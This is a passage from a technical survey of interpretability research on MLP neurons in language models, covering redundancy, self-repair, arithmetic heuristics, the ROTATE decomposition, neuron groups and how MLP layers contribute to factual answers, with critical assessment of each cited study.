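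Redundancy can hide a neuron's contribution even if no other neuron changes its behavior. Suppose that without two particular neurons, words starting with a vowel have a combined logit 2 below that of all other words, which gives them a probability of 12%. Each of the two neurons adds 6 to that logit. The probability is 99.99% with both neurons and 98% with either one alone. Removing one neuron therefore lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 88, although each neuron's direct contribution to the logit is the same throughout.

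Shilov and colleagues identified what the community does from the predictions that changed, without using token lists. All six neurons are in the first half of a 32-layer model, where a neuron tends to affect the output through later layers, so their token lists may not show a preference for words that start with a vowel. This would be easy to check.

Other communities are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Two neurons in layer 29 suppress "fraction" and related words. Removing them raises the probability of "fractions" in one sentence from 0.21 to 0.74.

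Surveys of output weights had found many suppression neurons but had not shown how much they matter. These experiments provide some causal evidence. A language model sorted the communities by function and put 19.5% of them in a class for token suppression. That class also includes some communities that promote a token regardless of context, and Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be inaccurate.

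Most predictions have no known community. On 10.3% of new prompts, a community of at most 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer, compared with about 3% when neurons were shuffled between communities. The true share could be higher than 10.3%, because the tests cover only the last position in the prompt and the method may miss groups that do exist.

### Neurons for arithmetic

Arithmetic makes it easier to say in advance which texts a neuron should affect. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They identified the important neurons by patching activations between prompts. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's behavior on these prompts.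 About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three.

They then compared when each neuron fires with which number tokens its value vector promotes. A neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore promotes the correct answer, 158, along with many wrong ones. Other neurons fire based on a single operand, for example when the first number is even. Their value vectors often carry information for later layers instead of promoting possible answers, so reading them through the vocabulary is a poor way to interpret them.

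Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics, and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. One neuron may promote numbers in a certain range, and another may promote numbers with a certain remainder. No single heuristic picks out the correct answer, but each raises its score slightly.

To test this, they set all the neurons of one type to zero. They measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly before. On prompts that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. It fell less on the others, so the neurons are at least partly specific to their heuristic. The model still answered most of the fitting prompts correctly, because other types of neurons also support the answer and because some neurons don't fire on every prompt they should.

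In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons from all the types that apply to a given prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from types that don't apply. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

These experiments support the combined description of each neuron: when it fires and what it promotes. They are weaker evidence for the token lists alone, because removing neurons that fire on a prompt should do more harm than removing neurons that don't, whatever their value vectors contain. A stricter test would look at the wrong answers the model gives after neurons are removed. If a neuron promotes the tokens 150 to 180, removing it and similar neurons should shift the model's answers out of that range.

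Another comparison does use the value vectors directly. For 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, Nikankin and colleagues summed the relevant neurons' direct contributions to the correct answer's logit. The total was slightly higher when the model was right. A shortage of relevant neurons didn't explain the errors, since the prompts the model got wrong had more of them on average. How strongly these neurons promote the correct answer seems to matter more than how many there are, but a slight difference across 100 prompts is modest support.

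### "Success" and "incorrect" in a reasoning model

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, found neurons with convincing token lists that did not control the output. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 3B on a puzzle in which it combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 20, 14 and 40 to reach 28. The trained model tries one combination after another and marks each as "(this works)" or as not equal to the target. The choice between "this" and "not" right after the opening parenthesis shows whether the model accepts its answer.

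Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. In each layer, they took the 50 value vectors closest to the probe's "correct" direction and the 50 closest to its "incorrect" direction. They chose the vectors without using token lists, but many of the lists matched the directions, especially in the second half of the model. One vector in layer 30 promotes "correctly", "accurately" and the Chinese word for "correct". Subtracting that vector promotes "wrong", "incorrect" and "invalid".

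They then set the "correct" vectors in layers 18 to 36 to zero, which removed 0.45% of the model's value vectors. After a correct attempt, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.70 according to the paper's text, or to 0.54 according to a figure caption. In either case, "this" was still the top token. The neurons help the model accept an answer, but it can usually do so without them.

Removing the "incorrect" vectors as well made the model fail more often, which is the opposite of what the top of their token lists would suggest. These neurons should be inactive after a correct attempt, and Lee and colleagues attribute the result to their closed gates, which make them subtract a little of "incorrect". For many of these neurons, the reversed list contains words for success. The explanation is plausible, but the second test also removes twice as many vectors, and Lee and colleagues ran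 random controls only for their attention experiments.

Switching off attention heads had a much larger effect. Lee and colleagues identified 33 heads that attend to the target number in the prompt. Switching off just three of them, all in layer 17, almost always stopped the model from accepting correct answers, so it kept searching. The activations of the "correct" neurons mostly dropped close to zero or below.

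The three heads normally drive these neurons, but removing the neurons does far less damage than removing the heads, so the heads must also influence the answer by another route. The token lists correctly describe which tokens the neurons promote, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that the model checks its work in these neurons.

The three heads may not be the whole mechanism either, since other scoring methods selected different sets that also worked. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, Lee and colleagues had to switch off hundreds of heads, and the model often rejected a correct answer before correcting itself.

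### When other components make up for a removed one

In redundant voting, the remaining neurons can keep doing exactly what they did before. In self-repair, later components respond to the removal and restore part of what was lost. The amount can be written as

self-repair = drop in the logit with later layers frozen − drop when later layers can respond

If the later layers are frozen at their original outputs when a neuron is removed, only the neuron's direct contribution is lost (along with any change in the final normalization). If a neuron directly adds 2.0 to a token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.8 when the later layers can respond, self-repair accounts for the other 1.2. A small effect from removing a neuron therefore doesn't show that its token list is wrong.

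In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers during factual recall and found that another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's most likely token. After a removal, these layers could restore some of that logit by suppressing it less, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest for suppression neurons. McGrath and colleagues saw the same effects in models trained without dropout, which might encourage models to compensate in this way.

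Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the repair to individual neurons. When they removed an attention head in layer 10 of Pythia 160M, last-layer neurons that had been erasing its output erased less.

The share of a direct effect that survives later layers varies widely, so a single correction factor for self-repair would be wrong for most neurons. In Oskin's main model, removing the top components had a little under half the effect that their direct contributions would predict. In the models that Oh and colleagues trained, the surviving share ranged from less than a tenth to about three quarters, depending on the type of neuron.

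Neighboring layers also partly cancel each other in an intact model, as Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. The average cosine between their outputs is −0.2, so if both outputs have the same length, the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's output.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output in the input to the next layer. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition almost linearly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the *same* direction as the missing output, most clearly in the earlier layers. A layer that normally cancels part of the previous layer's output can therefore replace part of that output when it is removed. They caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary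 use, and that a separate self-repair mechanism could be responsible.

The next layer also counteracts amplification. Patrawala and colleagues found that this correction starts to weaken once the previous layer's output is more than twice its normal size. They suggest that this may be why researchers who steer models with SAE features had to raise some features to as much as ten times their highest natural activation. GPT-2 doesn't show this correction between neighboring layers, which may have made it easier to steer with ten value vectors at a coefficient of 3. Patrawala and colleagues propose steering newer models along directions that the next layer doesn't counteract, but they haven't tested whether this needs less amplification.

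## Splitting mixed neurons into readable parts

Amplifying or removing a neuron changes its effect on every token at once. If its value vector mixes several unrelated concepts, neither experiment can separate them. The token list may not reveal them all either, because a strong concept can fill the top of the list and hide weaker ones.

Kurtosis offers a clue to such mixtures. Suppose a value vector is the sum of n equally strong parts, each of which pushes a few tokens hard, and that their token scores are independent. Then

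excess kurtosis of the sum = excess kurtosis of each part / n

Ten parts that each have an excess kurtosis of 100 would produce a value vector with an excess kurtosis of only 10. So a flat list may be a mixture of peaked lists, but it may also belong to a neuron unrelated to particular tokens.

Avrahamy and colleagues based their method, ROTATE, on this idea. They first checked that peaked lists tend to be readable, using "concept vectors", value vectors whose token lists are about a single topic. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

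They also tracked the value vectors of OLMo-2 7B over 4 trillion tokens of training. The median kurtosis started near zero, rose sharply early on and then leveled off, with the highest values in the middle and final layers. Training clearly creates the peaks, but some of the increase could come from changes in the unembedding matrix, which would also make the lists for random vectors more peaked.

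### How ROTATE works

ROTATE takes one weight vector w and searches for vectors that are similar to w but have more peaked token lists. It uses only the model's weights. The search adjusts a vector h, which defines a mirror, and reflects w in it:

v = w − 2h(w · h) / (h · h)

This is a Householder reflection, and it leaves the length of w unchanged. The search looks for the h that minimizes

loss = 1 − cos(v, w) − λ · log(1 + excess kurtosis of v's token scores)

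The first part of the loss penalizes vectors that point away from w, the last part rewards peaked lists, and λ sets the balance between them.

Avrahamy and colleagues call each resulting v a vocabulary channel. Repeating the search from new starting points mostly finds the same channel again. After each round, ROTATE therefore masks the tokens with the most extreme scores so that the next round finds a different peak. It also masks "glitch tokens" from the start, because these barely trained tokens have extreme vectors that would pull the search toward them. After 20 rounds, the channels accounted for 78% of the length of a typical gate vector with masking and 19% without it. The main experiments use 50 rounds per vector.

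Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B is an example of a mixed neuron that the method can separate. Its coefficient is positive on code with comparison operators and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One channel of its value vector has "negative" and "positive" as its top tokens, and others have closing brackets and dashes. The neuron promotes all of these tokens when its coefficient is positive. Three more channels have their strongest tokens at the bottom of the vocabulary ranking. One has "wasn't" and "didn't", another has "until", and the third has "wait". The neuron promotes these tokens when its coefficient is negative, which is consistent with the phrases that make it negative.

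### Tests of the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned. Most of the tests concern the gate vector, which helps determine when a neuron fires. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and some texts that matched it. The test then used 40 generated sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fit.

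To test completeness, they took texts that strongly activated the neuron and found the channel that best matched the model's state on each text. A judge model then tried to pick that channel's description out of five, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For comparison, they ran both tests on the 15 SAE features closest to each gate vector, describing the features in two ways.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE features | Faithfulness, chance | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, SAE features |
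|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40–0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.40–0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.49 |

ROTATE did better throughout, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. After correction for lucky guesses, the completeness scores imply that the judge recognized between 36% and 50% of the descriptions. The SAEs are also fairly easy to beat in this comparison, because they were trained to break up the residual stream rather than the weights of single neurons.

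Avrahamy and colleagues compared descriptions of whole neurons and report that those built from channels won two to three times as many comparisons as the alternatives. The judge's instructions may have helped, because a description could win if any one of its themes fit the text, with no penalty for irrelevant themes, and ROTATE's descriptions tend to list many.

### Would any vector produce readable channels?

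The search may find peaked lists only because it is designed to look for them. A single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the cosine penalty keeps the search near the neuron, and that penalty can be weak. With λ at 0.3, one of the settings that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, raising the excess kurtosis from 5 to 100 lowers the loss by about 0.85, enough to offset a drop in cosine from 1 to 0.15. Even lists from random vectors can look partly coherent, so a readable channel is not evidence that the neuron is related to the channel's topic.

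The chance scores in the table partly answer this objection. The chance score for completeness used descriptions from other neurons' channels, so beating it shows that the channels carry information about their own neuron. But the describing model also saw texts that matched each channel, and those texts may explain part of the score. A more direct control would be to run ROTATE on random vectors and compare how peaked the lists become at the same distance from the starting vector.

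Consistency between runs is weaker evidence. With four random starting points for each of 50 gate vectors, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, and their top tokens mostly overlapped. This shows the search reliably finds the same peaks, but it might do so for a random vector too, since the vector and the unembedding matrix stay the same from run to run.

The ablations are more convincing. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from the gate vector, the neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed on the others. The assignment method partly explains this result, because they assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product, which also helps determine how much the removal lowers the gate reading. But the method didn't guarantee that the activation would fall so far on the assigned texts or change so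 little on the others.

A decoding test for value vectors replaced a token's initial state with a scaled-up value vector, in a prompt designed to make the model repeat its input, and measured the share of generated tokens that were among a channel's top 50 tokens. Removing that channel from the value vector cut the share by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. The channels therefore carry separable information that the model can decode. But the test doesn't run the neuron in its own layer at an ordinary coefficient, so it doesn't show that the channels predict the neuron's effect on normal text.

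There is also reason to doubt that they would. In 20 gate vectors from Gemma, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ROTATE finds tokens the ordinary reading misses, but randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000. The channels are still related to the original list, since the 2.9% of tokens inside the top 200 is about 37 times the chance rate.

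If value vectors behave the same way, a typical token in a channel gets only an average push when the neuron fires, because the other parts of the vector cancel the channel's push. The channel would then be a real part of the weights but would not describe the neuron's direct effect. To settle this, one could remove single channels from value vectors in a running model and measure the logits on texts where the neuron fires.

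Simpler methods did worse than ROTATE. Reading the ordinary list 50 tokens at a time and describing each batch gave a faithfulness of 0.10 and a completeness of 4%. However, ROTATE can find only parts that line up with tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it misses neurons that regulate confidence or track position.

### Singular vectors of a whole layer

Instead of splitting one neuron, a researcher can look for readable directions in the whole matrix of value vectors. Millidge and Black proposed this in 2022, using the singular value decomposition. It writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each with a strength σ, a direction b that it reads and a direction a that it writes:

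W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

For an MLP's output matrix, b is a pattern of neuron activations and a is a vector in the residual stream, which the unembedding matrix can turn into a token list. In the later layers of GPT-2 models, Millidge and Black judged roughly 70% to 80% of the strongest directions readable. Random matrices gave no readable lists. Later papers that use the same decomposition include *Beyond Components* (2025), which applies it to both attention and MLP layers, and *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026).

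Directions with equal strengths are not unique. If σ₁ = σ₂, we can rotate a₁ and a₂ by some angle, and b₁ and b₂ by the same angle, without changing the matrix. A "fire" direction and a "law" direction of equal strength could just as well appear as two mixtures of fire and law. When the strengths are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix the directions.

Millidge and Black replied that the strengths they had measured were reasonably well spaced and that those of MLP matrices follow a power law. A power law spaces the first few strengths more widely than the rest, which makes their directions more stable. For example, if strength is inversely proportional to the square root of rank, the second strength is 29% below the first, but the 51st is only 1% below the 50th. Adding a little noise to the weights and repeating the decomposition would show which token lists are stable.

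The decomposition also requires its directions to be perpendicular, though the model's concepts need not be. Because it uses only the weights, it can return activation patterns that never occur on real text.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, start from activations instead. They record the coefficients of every neuron in a layer over many tokens and arrange them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then approximate it as

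A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z defines a group of neurons by giving each neuron a weight, and Y shows how strongly each group is active on each token. The weights in Z can have either sign, but the entries of Y can't be negative, so the factorization can add groups together but not subtract them. This method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. Summing a group's value vectors, weighted by Z, gives a single vector with its own token list.

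To test whether the groups affect the output, Shafran and colleagues amplified them in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B while the models continued the prompt "I think that". A judge scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the group's description. In later layers the descriptions came from the token lists, so the experiment also tests the vocabulary reading there. The groups beat SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labeled examples of the concept. But each score was the best result over seven strengths and both signs, so it measures a group's effect after the intervention has been tuned.

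A smaller experiment in GPT-2 Large helps explain why single neurons look mixed. The neuron groups for the seven days of the week share a core, and each day also has some neurons of its own. The table shows how amplifying three of these sets changed the logits.

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.4 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
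| Tuesday's own | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Sunday's own | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.6 |

The core neurons promote weekdays in general. Tuesday's own neurons barely raise "Tuesday" and select it mainly by lowering the other days. If the effects add, the two sets together put "Tuesday" 2.6 ahead of "Friday", its closest rival. Someone reading only the core neurons would find no preference for Tuesday, and someone reading only Tuesday's own neurons could mistake them for general suppressors of weekdays.

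Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 groups per layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says the method is competitive with SAEs in small tests but that large-scale comparisons are still limited.

### Training a model to be readable

The methods above interpret a finished model, while *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) changes the neurons before training. Its design combines an MLP layer from *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) with an attention layer from *Legible-by-Construction* (2026). Each MLP unit uses two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1, and computes either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B").

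Training also has to push the detectors toward clear yes-or-no values. Oskin first penalized v(1 − v), which is zero when a detector's value v is exactly 0 or 1. But a detector stuck permanently at 1 also incurs no penalty. Most detectors got stuck there, and only 2% remained useful. Oskin then added a penalty for detectors whose values hardly vary and let each unit learn how much to behave like an ordinary neuron. In the resulting 125-million-parameter model, 78% of the MLP detectors had clear yes-or-no values that varied with the input, and the model predicted text about as well as a conventional one.

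A detector can be decisive even if a person can't name what it detects. The ordinary vocabulary reading gave a recognizable category for only 38.7% of the units, or 65.3% when a tuned lens was also allowed. The test used only seven categories, so it may have missed some readable units. In the last layer, where direct effects matter most, only about 10% were readable through the unembedding matrix. Oskin attributes this to units that make small adjustments to many logits.

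Readable units made some predictions easier to explain. In a model trained to keep its detectors from firing together, about 15 components account for most of the prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger", compared with about 1,200 in a conventional model of the same size. The 15 include MLP units that fire on words such as "longer" and "weaker". Explaining predictions that depend mainly on attention still takes hundreds of components in the new model. These results come from a single training run for each design.

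Even in the model without that extra pressure, many concepts were spread across several units. Removing one "A and B" unit usually had almost no effect on the loss, while removing all of them raised it by 0.65. In the first layer, restoring four directions of their combined output recovered 95% of the effect, because many units were near copies of each other. Layers 9 and 10 needed about 256 directions. One unit could detect a newline as well as the whole layer, but a signal for clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units and did not correspond to any token.

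## Factual answers: how much readable MLP updates supply at the last position

When a model processes the prompt "The capital of Poland is", each MLP layer adds a vector to the residual stream at the last token, "is". Researchers know the correct answer is "Warsaw", so they can measure how much of its score comes from these additions and check whether the neurons responsible have token lists that would lead a reader to expect "Warsaw".

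### From Poland to Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the logit lens to track how the answer forms across layers. Their prompt gave one completed example and then asked for the capital of Poland. In the first half of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the lens produced nonsense. "Poland" was the top token from layer 15 to layer 18. The MLP update in layer 19 changed the top token to "Warsaw", which remained on top through the last layer. Larger models, including the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, also tended to promote the country before the capital.

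The title refers to word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If the layer 19 update works like the difference between "Warsaw" and "Poland", adding it to a state that represents "China" should give "Beijing". (*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that such arithmetic works only in the part of a model's state that carries meaning, as opposed to spelling and the like.)

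To test this, Merullo and colleagues used meaningless texts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", after which GPT-2 medium predicts "China". They replaced the outputs of the last six MLP layers with the vector from the Poland prompt. They ran the same test with vectors for capitalizing a word and for putting a verb in the past tense.

| Task | Correct answer became the top token | No real effect | Same test in GPT-J |
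|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% | Weak |
| Lowercase to capitalized | 53.5% | 4% | Strong |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% | Weak |

The copied vector is the same for every country, so it can't by itself choose the capital. Let x be the residual stream in the China text and o the copied vector. Leaving out the normalization and the remaining attention layers, the lead of "Beijing" over "Warsaw" is

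lead = (u_Beijing − u_Warsaw) · x + (u_Beijing − u_Warsaw) · o

The second term has the same value whether the text mentions China or Peru, so only the first term can favor Beijing for one and Lima for the other. The copied vector can raise capitals above countries, but the link between China and Beijing must come from the rest of the model. The ranks fit this account, since the correct capital was typically in about tenth place even without the vector, and the vector moved it to about third.

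Part of the vector's effect is on the form of the answer. Without a completed example, GPT-2 medium tends to start a full sentence ("The capital of Poland is…"), and it named the capital immediately in only 5.6% of cases. Inserting the vector raised this to 33.0%.

The sequence disappears when the prompt already contains the answer. After a sentence stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" was the top token from layer 16, and "Poland" never came first. Merullo and colleagues also removed MLP layers from each model, starting with the last. Removing 24 from BLOOM reduced its accuracy by 17% on a task that required copying a color word from the prompt, and by 73%, to 1%, when the word had to be capitalized. The models' accuracy on capitals followed the same pattern, so the later MLP layers matter much more for answers that the prompt doesn't contain.

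But models can recall facts without this sequence. GPT-2 medium correctly named a country's official language 71% of the time without the country first becoming the top-ranked token. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals. Even that may be too broad, since they mostly failed to find it for noun plurals.

### Several weak preferences add up

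In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked at how the different parts of a model combine. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of", covering ten relations, and tested them mainly on Pythia 2.8B. They kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens, usually first.

For each prompt, one study divided the answer's logit, measured relative to the vocabulary average, into direct contributions at the last position. Some attention heads promote words associated with the subject, whether or not those words fit the question. Others promote many answers of the right type, and some do both. The MLP layers mostly promote answers of the right type, by amounts that hardly depend on the subject.

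The MLP layers supplied 30% of the correct answer's logit, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. These figures leave out several components that lower the answer's logit. Leaving them out can matter a lot, because Oskin found that downward contributions in ordinary text are typically several times as large as the net contribution.

The token lists show that the MLP layers promote a general category of answers. For the England prompt, Chughtai and colleagues summed the outputs of all the MLP layers at the last position and read the sum through the vocabulary. The top tokens were "Budapest", "Oslo", "Birmingham" and "Belfast", and "London" was not in the top 50. For a prompt about the country of the Eiffel Tower, the list included many countries, but "France" was not in the top 50 either.

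An invented example shows how such parts can still produce the right answer. The table gives each part's contribution to four possible next tokens after "The capital of Poland is" and omits mixed heads for simplicity.

| Part | Warsaw | Polish | London | Budapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | **2.5** | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | **2.0** | 1.0 |
| MLP layers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | **2.0** |
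| Sum | **5.0** | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Each part gives its highest score to a different token, none of them Warsaw. But Warsaw scores well in all three, so its total is the highest by 2.0. If these were the only tokens, Warsaw's probability would be 0.74.

The MLP layers supply 30% of Warsaw's logit in this example, the same share as in Pythia. They supply 1.5 points of Warsaw's 2.5-point lead over "Polish", but reduce its lead over Budapest by 0.5 points. A component's share of the answer's logit therefore doesn't show how much it increased that answer's lead over similar ones.

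Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct path to the logits while preserving its effect on later layers. For capitals, removing the MLP path raised the loss by 223%, compared with 206% for relation heads, 91% for mixed heads and 67% for subject heads. Removing the MLP path raised the loss most in four of the eight relations they report. The MLP layers can affect the loss this much without favoring the correct capital because they raise capitals above the thousands of words that aren't capitals.

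This division of labor may not hold in larger models. In Pythia 6.9B, heads that attend only to the relation often favored the correct answer, because information about the subject had already reached those positions. Even in the smaller model, for some relations, the MLP layers had indirect effects that depended on the subject, which Chughtai and colleagues don't explain.

### Value neurons and query neurons

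The totals for whole MLP layers could come from a few strong neurons or from thousands of weak ones. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, scored each neuron by how much its sub-update raises the log probability of the answer w:

score = log p(w | x + mv) − log p(w | x)

Here x is the residual stream at the neuron's layer before the MLP writes to it, mv is the neuron's sub-update, and both probabilities come from the logit lens. A neuron that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same score, 0.69, as one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8. The score can therefore pick out neurons that act before the answer is likely. Unlike a direct contribution, it also depends on how much the neuron raises competing tokens.

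They used 3,141 questions for the original Llama 7B and 1,350 for GPT-2 large, all with answers that were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months. For each question, they set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero and reran the model. They compared the results with those from zeroing ten neurons chosen in other ways. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer.

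| Basis for choosing ten neurons | Llama 7B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Rise in log probability | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Coefficient divided by the answer's rank on the token list | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Answer's rank on the token list | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| Coefficient | 22.9% | 8.6% |
| Length of the sub-update | 22.6% | 8.1% |

The token list helps find neurons that matter, especially when combined with the coefficient. Neither the coefficient alone nor the length of the sub-update helps. Geva and colleagues used that length in 2022 to choose the neurons for their study of promotion and elimination. The longest sub-updates evidently often do something other than promote the answer.

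The next table shows the sum of the scores in Llama 7B. The MLP share is the MLP sum divided by the total for attention and MLP neurons.

| Answer type | Attention, net | MLP, net | MLP share | MLP, positive scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.7 | 2.5 | 27% | 77.4 |
| Capital | 5.5 | 5.1 | 48% | 77.6 |
| Country | 6.9 | 3.6 | 34% | 69.8 |
| Color | 4.0 | 4.9 | 55% | 90.6 |
| Number | 2.4 | 6.5 | 73% | 71.6 |
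| Month | 5.4 | 2.8 | 34% | 69.1 |

The share varies widely with the type of answer, so the 30% from Pythia doesn't apply generally. The two measures also differ, and scores based on log probability add up only approximately. For capitals, the positive MLP scores add up to 77.6 and the negative ones to about −72.5, for a net of 5.1. The top 100 neurons together score 6.3, more than the net for all the MLP neurons.

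Yu and Ananiadou use the term "value neurons" for neurons that directly promote the answer. (This is a different use of "value" from the value vector, which every MLP neuron has.) Removing the top 100 MLP neurons and the top 200 attention neurons for each question lowered the answer's probability by 99.6% in Llama 7B and 99.2% in GPT-2 large. Removing 300 random neurons lowered it by 0.14%. So a few hundred neurons are necessary as a group, but the test removed both kinds together and doesn't measure the effect of the MLP neurons alone.

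It also doesn't show whether the neurons favor the correct answer over others of the same type, and many probably don't. A value neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2 large has "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland" near the top of its list. In the same model, 71 neurons were among the top 300 value neurons on more than half of the questions about capitals. Because its list is fixed, a neuron can't favor Warsaw on one question and Rome on another if its activation is positive on both. Removing these neurons and measuring how far the other capitals fall would show how much the neurons contribute to the choice.

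Query neurons help to activate value neurons. To find them, Yu and Ananiadou took the dot product of each earlier neuron's sub-update with the input weights of the value neurons. Removing the top 1,000 query neurons from the early and middle MLP layers lowered the answer's probability by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for random neurons. Yet most query neurons had no readable token list. One of the few exceptions, in layer 7 of Llama 7B, has a list that includes "Belgium", "Ireland" and "Vienna", but also "Kansas" and "wings". Searching the token lists for "Warsaw" would therefore find some of the value neurons but miss most of the query neurons.

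### Measurements on newer models

Recent studies rarely give a percentage for the MLP layers' share of the answer's logit, but several measure related quantities. *ACE* (2025), a study of questions that require combining several facts, removed two sets of 27 neurons from Qwen3 8B. Accuracy was 3.2% after removing neurons whose token lists contained the correct answer, and 59.4% after removing neurons that had high importance scores but no such connection to the answer. This is strong evidence that the readable neurons matter, although the first set may have contained neurons with larger effects. A fairer comparison would match the two sets by the size of their direct contributions.

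*Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that MLP layers also matter more than attention layers for predicting factual tokens. The paper compares them by removing layers, so the result includes indirect effects.

For Llama 3.1 8B, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) examined prompts in which a false statement competes with a known fact. The last layer supplied about half of the final logit for both the true and false answers. Attention and MLP layers contributed very little before about layer 23 of 32. A layer that boosts both answers by a similar amount may have little effect on which one the model favors. The late rise contrasts with GPT-2, where the last layer often suppresses the correct answer.

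Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, measured how models choose between two answers of the same type. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and the same text with 2020. The correct answers are Real Madrid and Juventus. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly.

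While the model processed the 2020 prompt, they inserted what attention at the last position had taken directly from the year in the 2010 prompt. They then measured how far the gap between the two answers' logits moved toward its 2010 value:

recovery = (gap after the change − gap for 2020) / (gap for 2010 − gap for 2020)

On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the MLP layers at the last position added between 0.37 and 0.49 when their outputs were free to change. With their outputs fixed at the 2020 values, recovery was at most 0.01. Attention therefore brings the year to the last position in a form that favors neither club, and the MLP layers turn it into a preference for one of them.

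A general push toward football clubs would cancel out in this measure, so these MLP layers help choose between answers of the same type. This is more than Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and questions differ and Niwa and colleagues include indirect effects among the layers at the last position. But when Niwa and colleagues measured only direct contributions, they also found that MLP layers in the upper part of each model favored the answer for the right year.

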